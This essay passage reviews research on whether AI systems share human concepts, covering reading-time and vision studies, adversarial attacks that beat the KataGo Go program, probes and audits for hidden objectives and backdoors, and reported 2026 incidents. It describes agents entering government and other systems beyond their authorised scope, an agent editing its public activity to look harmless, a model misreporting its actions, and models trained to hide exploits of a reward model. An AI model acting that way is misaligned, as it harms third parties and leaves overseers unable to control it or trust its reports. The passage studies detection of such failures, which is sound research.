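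The larger models' errors were mainly on nouns and adjectives, including names, where they predicted faster reading than people showed. For example, a reader might pause at the name of an obscure chemical, but a model trained on thousands of documents containing that name can predict it fairly well. Later work found that word frequency explains the trend, because larger models predict rare words better than smaller models do, and better than readers do.

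In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler followed eight Pythia models through training. Most of them predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of their 300 billion training tokens. After that, their predictions got worse. The researchers also trained much smaller models, and among the smallest of these, the larger ones still predicted reading times better. Similarity to human readers therefore rises and then falls with both training and size, much like the right-hand side of Olah's curve.

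Larger models also did worse at predicting brain activity. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used the same three model families to predict the brain scans of 78 people listening to stories and of two small groups reading short passages, and found this pattern in both sets of scans. The result for the short passages is weaker, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers averaged over participants.

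### What reading times measure

It isn't clear that any of this concerns concepts. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue that reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word when they first reach it, and the brain needs much of that time to prepare the next eye movement, so the eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully worked out how the word fits the sentence.

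Among 470 people reading 55 passages, word frequency and word-pair statistics tracked reading times better than the statistics of longer sequences did. During training, the Pythia models matched readers best at about the point where their predictions were most like these simple statistics.

That point is around step 1,000, which is also roughly where Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form. So a Pythia model starts to move away from human reading times at about the time it begins to form anything we would call a concept. If Michaelov and Levy are right, the decline shows that the model has learned more about language than people have time to use as they read, though those people may know just as much.

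The decline may not be general. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same Chinese text and tested them on three sets of Chinese reading times. The numbers below show how much surprisal from three of the five sizes improved predictions of total reading time late in training. They depend on the amount of data, so they can only be compared within a row.

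| Reading material | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The same models move closer to readers of a novel and further from readers of an encyclopaedia. Simple statistics can't fully explain the difference. The largest model's predictions moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount for the novel and the news reports, but it lost only 3% of its best fit on the novel and 24% on the news. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of text may matter, but they had only one story, so they can't separate the effect of its genre from the effects of its other features.

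### Images: better accuracy, different mistakes

Early results for vision were encouraging too. In 2014 Cadieu and colleagues reported that deep networks rivalled the representations in primate inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. But in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley and colleagues concluded that the trend had reversed and that networks built for performance were becoming worse models of this region. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the same point about biology in general.

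A network could process images differently from a brain and still sort them into the same categories. To check whether the categories match, researchers compare the network's mistakes with people's. Clear images aren't much use for this, because two systems that rarely make mistakes will seem to agree. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both wrong on about 90% of images.

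In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used images distorted by blur, noise and other effects, and grouped the distortions by how difficult people found them. They measured how often a person and a model failed on the same images and, when both failed, how often they gave the same wrong answer. The models were usually more accurate than people on undistorted images. On distorted ones, no model's pattern of failures matched people's as closely as people's matched each other's. This supports Donald Hobson's claim that image classifiers can match human accuracy without having human concepts.

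More encouragingly, on moderately difficult images, several models agreed with people about which wrong answer to give almost as much as people agreed with each other. The most consistently human-like models were those trained on both images and language, so learning from human descriptions may bring models' visual concepts closer to ours. However, the human baseline comes from only four people for each type and level of distortion.

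Image and video generators also pick up some specific habits of human perception. A face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque, but people hardly notice the change when the whole face is upside down. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 generators on pairs of original and altered pictures and measured how much the alteration increased each generator's prediction error. Altering the faces also increased the error much more when they were upright. In the best case, the increase in error correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings of how unnatural the change looked. For scenes with inconsistent lighting, the correlation was 0.64.

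Squaring these gives R² values of about 0.71 and 0.41, a surprisingly good match for generators that weren't trained on the ratings. Generators that reacted more strongly to the alterations generally agreed better with people, with some exceptions. For example, people noticed when a reflection was slightly the wrong colour, but the generators reacted less to that change.

### Why the trends can point in opposite directions

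These studies measure different things, and a single system can become more like us on one measure and less like us on another. The same cause can produce both changes. For example, a language model that learns about obscure chemicals will predict their names better than most readers do, and its judgements about who is to blame for a chemical spill may also become more like ours.

Reading times partly reflect human limits, such as how little time the eyes have and how few rare words people know. A system without those limits will probably differ from us, which is harmless in itself. Of the three situations described at the beginning, this is the one in which the system merely represents language differently. The experiments on blame measure human judgement, which is what we want a model to match when we ask it to treat people fairly. Moving away from that judgement would be a problem however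 clever the model's reasons were.

Olah's curve might also hold for each skill separately, with models becoming more human-like until they overtake us at that skill and less so afterwards. Most of the results are consistent with this. Models aren't clearly better than people at the everyday reasoning in CogGym, and they are still becoming more human-like at it. They are ahead of us on clear photographs, and networks built for accuracy have become worse models of the visual brain. The fit also declines for the later language models, whose word prediction Oh and Schuler call "superhuman".

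I don't think this is strong support, however, because the pattern is easy to read into the results afterwards. The Chinese models got closer to readers of one text and further from readers of another while becoming better at the same task. A proper test would compare models' judgements with people's on one subject as the models went from worse than people to better. This would be difficult for moral questions, since there is no agreed way to tell when a model's moral judgement is better than ours.

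### How far can anyone trust these measures?

Whether larger models fit brain data better can depend heavily on the method. Lin and Schuler used surprisal, which is one number per word, and found that larger models fitted worse. Most other researchers fit a set of weights that maps a model's internal activity to brain activity. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scan studies from 2023 to 2025, 22 of which used this approach. They found that larger models usually fit better, and see this as support for extending the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to brains. The hypothesis is mainly a claim that AI models come to resemble each other as they improve.

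But larger models also have more internal activity that can be fitted to brain data. One study in the review compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. The advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed once the researchers accounted for the number of dimensions. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

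In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this kind of fitting can identify the right model. They started with 4.5 million human answers about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted 20 vision models to these answers by letting each model reweight and mix its internal features. Then they used one fitted model at a time to produce artificial answers, with about as much random variation as people show. Finally, they fitted all 20 models to the artificial answers from scratch and checked which predicted them best.

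When the method was tested on artificial answers produced by one of the models, that model should have won. But even with millions of answers, it won less than 80% of the time. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time, so the method works to some extent, but its mistakes tended to favor certain models. The procedure gives a model with 1,000 features a million adjustable weights, which is enough to make quite different models look alike.

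Real comparisons are harder than this, because none of the candidates is a human brain. If the method often can't identify the right answer when it is among the candidates, a small lead for one model is weak evidence that it is the most like us.

The problem is worst for studies that fit many weights, including most of the brain-scan studies. CogGym, which compares models' answers with people's, and the studies that compare mistakes on distorted images fit almost none. I trust those results more, although they only cover behaviour.

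A perfect human simulator, for example, would get a perfect score on CogGym. The experiments also cover only situations that psychologists thought of, so even very close agreement on them is weak evidence of agreement on the unusual plans that an AI's search might find.

### What a developer would have seen

Models' judgements on CogGym slowly became more human from 2024 to 2026, with no obvious turning point. The overall direction is reassuring, but these scores are averages too, so they could hide a serious change in a single experiment.

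A developer who tracked how well models fit English reading times would have had a warning very early in the training of almost every model, before it could do anything dangerous. The fit then got worse gradually. But the warning would have been the same for harmless and dangerous models, so developers would soon have learned to ignore it.

Judged by accuracy alone, vision models would have seemed to progress steadily towards human recognition and beyond it. Comparing their mistakes with people's would have revealed the remaining differences, but only on images deliberately made harder.

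Of these measures, only CogGym covers concepts close to human values, such as blame and moral permission. On the same topic, Gemini matches people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes within a single paper. A developer checking whether a model's concept of blame was drifting would have to track each experiment separately across successive models, and look closely at the cases where people agree with each other but the model's answers differ from theirs.

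## Have mismatches gone unnoticed in systems that were already strong?

Tracking a system's judgements over time helps only if somebody tests the cases where it goes wrong. For about three years, nobody tested such cases well enough in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A good player therefore has to judge which groups are safe. The Go program KataGo learns to do this by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

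KataGo came out in 2019. Early in its training it was beating ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 games against four leading professionals. Many professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo to practise and analyse their games.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at 4,096 visits per move, a setting they estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans. The attacker lost to human amateurs, so it wasn't a better Go player in general. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually put its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

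KataGo's version of "safe group" therefore matches the human concept for ordinary groups but wrongly includes some rings that are about to die. People can easily explain the danger to a novice, and can also exploit it. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the trick against several other strong Go programs.

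The flaw was there long before anyone found it, since the attack also worked well on a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training. It didn't work well on a much earlier version, and an attack trained on that early version didn't work well on the later ones. Weak and strong systems can therefore have different flaws, so studying a weak system may not reveal the flaws of a strong one.

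As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. Self-play may partly explain why. An opponent with the same flaw doesn't exploit it, so KataGo could play a huge number of games against itself without learning to detect when its rings were in danger.

More search helps KataGo a little. The attacker's win rate fell to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. In the earlier example of an AI choosing among options, more search made failure more likely, because the AI used its faulty concept to decide which options were harmless. KataGo's search follows the rules of Go, so it can sometimes detect the capture in advance, but an AI searching for harmless plans has no such rules to determine what counts as harm.

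### Repairs that worked until the next attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with endangered rings. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Anyone who tested the new version against only that attacker would have thought the repair had worked.

Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker more training, and it began to win again. The contest continued in work by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and these are the results for attacks on rings:

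| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows aren't a controlled comparison, since the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo used much more search in the last row. But the last two versions still lost most of their games, even though they had over twice as much of the repair training as the May 2023 version.

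Tseng and colleagues also tried to exhaust the possible attacks by alternating, for nine rounds, between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat nearly all the attackers it had met. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. Changing the network's design didn't remove the flaw either, which makes self-play the most likely cause.

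The ring attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People found these variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against, but a defence KataGo had learned for one variation often failed on another. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, a feature amateurs easily learn. KataGo seems to have to learn the defence separately for each kind of ring, whereas a person who has the concept needs to learn it only once.

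Researchers also found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. An attacker exploiting it won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

After the repairs, attackers needed more computing power for each improvement in their win rate. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, attacks might take too much computing power to be practical. But Go should be an easy case for such repairs, because the rules determine who won, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the developers knew exactly which flaw they were trying to fix.

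### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely through self-play, with no human games in its training data. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a search for human concepts inside it using probes, small models trained to detect a concept from a network's internal activity. The probes easily detected many human chess concepts in the finished network. Many of these became detectable during training at around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

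This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for concepts that help a player win at chess. It is weaker evidence that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves.

Other researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human games. The researchers extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, without deciding beforehand what to look for, and used its training history to choose complex positions that illustrated them. Four of the world's best grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving others of the same kind.

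AlphaZero had been superhuman for about five years by then, so this difference also went unexplained for a long time. It did no harm, because AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts helped it win, which is what its developers wanted. The case also gives some reason to hope that people can catch up with an AI whose concepts are better than theirs. But four elite grandmasters are a very small and unusual group, and a chess player can check an unfamiliar idea by playing it out.

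The chess researchers looked for things AlphaZero understood better than people, while the Go researchers looked for things KataGo understood worse, so neither search was likely to find what the other was looking for. AlphaZero's training method doesn't prevent blind spots, either. Wang and colleagues describe work by Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker beat a replica of AlphaZero at Go in 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits.

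### Images that fool only the classifier

Researchers noticed the mismatch in image classifiers early but still haven't managed to remove it. Szegedy and colleagues showed in a 2014 paper that tiny, carefully chosen changes that people don't notice can make a network mislabel a picture. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples.

A simplified classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of a picture's n pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a label according to whether the total is above or below zero. Someone who knows the weights can change every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total. If the weights have an average size of w, the total rises by

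ε × n × w

With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and changes of 0.01, the total rises by 15. If changes of the same size have random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 0.04. A developer could therefore test the classifier on thousands of slightly noisy pictures and find nothing wrong. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

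Wang and colleagues describe training a classifier on adversarial examples as somewhat effective but expensive, and it can make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Ten years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper, Tseng and colleagues still listed image classifiers among the systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs. The models' unusual mistakes on blurred and noisy images showed that they can also fail without a deliberate attack.

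Researchers can define their goal exactly: a classifier is robust on a picture if no change of up to ε per pixel alters its label. Despite this clear target and many years of work, the problem is only partly solved, so noticing a mismatch early doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Ordinary photographs rarely contain such carefully chosen changes, so most users of a classifier would have had little reason to complain.

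### From the act to its discovery in 2026

AI agents use tools such as web browsers, so their mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. One model had to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI meant its models to use published statistics. Instead, this one gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

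Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The model entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The company notified the agency on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The government's systems hadn't detected the access.

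OpenAI found this incident only because another one, its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July, led the company to review billions of earlier runs. Even then, OpenAI didn't immediately know everything that had happened. In the September email, its security team said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

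Anthropic also found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest of the evaluations to April.

Other cases were noticed sooner. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. In September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot during a training run. A monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later,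 according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

| Incident | First act | Discovery | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | By 30 July | Up to four months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 54 days at most |
| AISI's evaluation | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |
| OpenAI's offline agent | 20 September | 20 September | 15 minutes |

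The intervals get shorter down the table, perhaps partly because monitoring has improved. But they would probably seem to shrink anyway, because nobody has yet had time to discover a recent act that stays hidden for months. Suppose every incident takes between 0 and 100 days to discover, with each length equally likely. Developers will have found all the incidents from 100 days ago, after an average of 50 days, but only a tenth of those from 10 days ago, after an average of five days.

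### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI caught a related problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, and in late September shelved the launch it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

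This is another example of the detection and correction that optimists hope for, but OpenAI knew what to test for because its long-running model had already failed in a similar way. Before 2022, KataGo's developers had no such reason to test how it handled rings of stones.

The newer model was also worse than the older one in this respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The company still had to investigate what caused the regression.

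Holding back a model also protects people only from what it would do after release. The model that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Different concepts or plain disregard?

An agent that enters a system without permission might have drawn the boundary of the concept "permission" in the wrong place, for example by treating anything it can reach as allowed. Or it might understand permission as people do but have a wrong goal that leads it to enter anyway.

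The strongest evidence comes from AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, in simulated networks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5. In some tests, it attacked targets even after the evaluators told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway.

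This looks like disregard, since Astra had put the action in the right category, but its reasons make that less clear. Sometimes it judged the action harmless, which would be an exception the evaluators hadn't allowed. At other times it reasoned that nobody had explicitly forbidden the action, which is closer to a different view of what permission means. A model's written reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to what produced its behaviour. And Astra may have suspected that it was in a simulation, in which case it might have behaved differently towards real targets.

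In AISI's July incident, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to appear harmless. It must have had some idea of what people would object to, or it wouldn't have known what to change. AISI still can't tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and calls the evidence mixed. The evaluators hadn't told it to avoid deceiving people online, and some of the runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible to complete within its intended scope.

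Public accounts of the Medicare portal case mostly describe what the model did, with little about how it classified its own actions. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model had trouble getting the information and then took unauthorised actions, which is consistent with either interpretation.

People may not agree about the boundary either. The same review found that OpenAI's agents had retrieved information from a health reporting system in Victoria, and IT-Online reports that it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. If the people responsible for a system can't say exactly what is allowed, an agent that judges it differently doesn't necessarily have a mismatch with a human concept.

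To separate the two explanations, developers could ask an agent which of many described actions it has permission to take, and compare its answers with people's before observing what it does. Consistently different answers would suggest that it has a different concept of permission. If its answers matched people's but it then took actions it had called forbidden, it would more likely be disregarding the limits it had described. Even then, the agent might be predicting how people would answer while using a different concept to choose its actions.

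### What the known cases leave out

Some mismatches may still be undiscovered. OpenAI said its review could uncover more incidents, and AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Mismatches that developers fix quickly are also likely to be missing from the evidence. Wang and colleagues found another flaw in KataGo before they found the ring attack. An attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search by tricking it into passing too early, which made it lose under the computer scoring rules. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. The ring attack is much more interesting because repairs didn't stop it for good. Self-play also tends to remove easily exploited flaws before anyone sees them, so nobody can count those either.

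Leaving out mismatches that nobody has found makes mismatches seem easier to discover than they are, and leaving out those that were fixed quickly makes them seem harder to fix. The known cases prove that a strong system can keep a serious mismatch for years, but they don't show what share of mismatches last that long. KataGo is better evidence than most because Wang and colleagues expected it to be unusually hard to beat and didn't choose it for its weaknesses.

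Reviewers can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed. Suppose one method of searching old records finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second method found a quarter of the incidents on the first list. If it also found a quarter of all incidents, there are about 60 in total, and the two methods together have found only 30. This works only if the methods are independent and every incident is about equally easy to find. If both methods tend to miss the same incidents, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

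## Can tests reveal a mismatch that ordinary behaviour does not show?

Nobody knew that KataGo misjudged rings of stones until researchers trained an opponent to look for its weaknesses. A good test would find such a flaw before it did any harm, but it is hard to tell whether a test is good. If a test finds no flaw, there may be none, or the test may have missed one. Researchers check a test by deliberately training a model to give answers that differ from what it represents internally, then seeing whether the test can detect the gap without using what they already know about it.

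Most of these methods examine a network's internal activity as well as its answers. A recent theorem gives one reason to think answers alone may not be enough.

### What correct feedback can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem of the two SmartVault reporters mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows show what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the score the agent is trained to maximise.

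In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather. The AI and its developers can see measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine is a latent variable. It affects these measurements, but nobody measures it directly, so the developers can't base the AI's score on it.

An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most likely. That is, if the agent answers y to a question about Y, then for every other possible value ŷ:

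P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

An honest agent can be wrong, but Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem enough to make such an agent honest.

Two more theorems show how this can fail. Both concern an "evaluation simulator", which is like a human simulator except that the evaluator need not be human. If, during training, the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training method does not favour one agent over another that does equally well.

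The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that training may go wrong. It also depends heavily on the assumption that training is "indifferent", but real training methods can favour some solutions over others, as weight decay did in the grokking experiments.

The theorems also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so honesty is hard to guarantee even when they share all their concepts. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption excludes ontology mismatch, and they ask what an honest answer would be if the question refers to something absent from the agent's world model. But the impossibility result covers only feedback that depends on behaviour, so it does not rule out inspecting the agent's internals.

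### Alice, Bob and the probe

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer yes-or-no questions in two ways. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, with Bob in the prompt, a model would say a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. The researchers made 96 quirky models, using eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

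They then used probes to look for the correct answers inside the models while the models were answering as Bob. The activity of one layer of a network is a list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Training sets the weights so that true statements score higher than false ones. One method is to subtract the average activity for false statements from the average for true statements and use the differences as weights.

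Suppose a layer has only two numbers. The first is 1 when a statement is true, and the second is 1 when the model is about to call it true. On questions that Alice and Bob answer differently, the numbers look like this:

| Name in the prompt | Statement | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | True | 1 | 1 |
| Alice | False | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | True | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | False | 0 | 1 |

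A probe that uses only the first number gets every question right, while one that uses only the second gets all of Alice's questions right and all of Bob's wrong. Developers who have labels only for Alice's questions can't tell which probe they have trained.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured AUROC, which is how often a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best method averaged 0.79. Probes trained to copy Bob scored 0.53 and probes trained and tested on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87, so the best method closed about three quarters of the gap between them. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

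This is good evidence that a probe can detect the truth when a model's answers are false. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output.

The models had also learned the correct answers from Alice's questions, and a probe could read them from the network's activity almost as easily when the prompt named Bob as when it named Alice. KataGo seems different, since Tseng and colleagues concluded that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes. A probe can't recover a concept that the network doesn't have. The same problem could arise with a messy ontology mismatch, in which nothing inside the network corresponds closely to the human concept.

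The main weakness of probes is that each one tests for a concept somebody has already thought of. Like the internal measures that Nanda and colleagues used to follow grokking, probes work best when researchers already know what they are looking for.

Some methods need fewer labels, but they did worse. One looked for a direction in the network's activity along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. It closed 54% of the gap when applied to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when applied to all the questions.

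### Looking for anything unusual

Developers who don't know what a mismatch looks like could look for activity that differs from normal. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new question departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without any examples of Bob's mistakes. The detector may have responded partly to Bob's name, but probably not only to that, because it did less well on three sets of questions where the model had hardly learned to answer differently as Bob.

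The method relies on its normal reference examples being free of the mismatch. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this with image classifiers that had a planted backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers the wrong label. Three versions of its detector scored between 0.97 and 1.00 with clean reference images. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger, the scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.93. When they contained a different trigger instead, the scores barely changed. A concept that has been slightly wrong since early in training might affect far more than 5% of the reference examples, and the detector would then treat it as normal.

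In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a version of the SmartVault out of short computer programs. In each program, a robber and a protector alter a virtual vault. Three measurements then check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond". The robber might take the diamond and leave a rock hard enough to pass the hardness check, while other code fakes the other two measurements.

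The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements. They then tried to identify the programs in which all three measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. They had correct labels only for simple programs with no successful tampering. The baselines were models trained directly on the simple programs or on all the measurements.

One of the better techniques uses examples of clumsy tampering to train a probe. If two measurements detect a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained the probe to recognise these inconsistent cases, then used it on programs where all three agreed. It beat the baselines on the vault programs, on stories about an AI that fakes its profits, and on an artificial task about edited text, but it was less accurate than a model trained on the true answers.

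No technique closed much of the gap on the fourth task, finding programs that pass all their tests but are still wrong. This task is the closest to what developers face in practice. Much of the failure is explained by the models being poor at predicting the test results. Failed tampering also left no strong evidence in this task, so the technique had less to learn from. Developers who have already trained away a system's clumsy failures may have the same problem.

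### Audits of models with a secret

Probes for truth need a question to start from, but investigators in an auditing game know only that something may be wrong with a model and have to work out what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which researchers had trained a model to exploit the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, and some made good use of tools for examining the network's internals.

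Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word by prompting the model and by examining its internal activity. Later tools can accept broader questions than a probe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes activation oracles, which are language models trained to interpret another model's internal activity, and proposes training a second personality within a model to report what the first one conceals.

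*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made audits easier to compare by planting 14 behaviours in 56 models. For example, one model secretly favours Russia's interests, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. All 56 models were trained not to admit to their planted behaviour. An AI investigator then questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

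| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many prepared openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus making the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus giving the model many texts to complete | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools all worked without examining the model's internals. Examining the internals did help in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator identified one model's bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16, but with a list of active features it succeeded in eight. In other cases the investigator had the evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The tool showed features related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions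 about puzzles and code.

The investigators' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across tools, they succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned from examples of the behaviour rather than descriptions of it, and had then gone through the stronger form of training against confession. No tool raised the success rate on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points.

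A clean audit therefore offers only modest reassurance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or about 30%. If it detects only 22%, the chance falls to about 44%. Real audits do raise false alarms, and developers have no answer key for checking which of ten guesses is right.

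Some audits may fail because the model does not reliably show its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models for this. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in over half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, and the paper's own method worked on all of them, but those were the models with the clearest behaviours to find.

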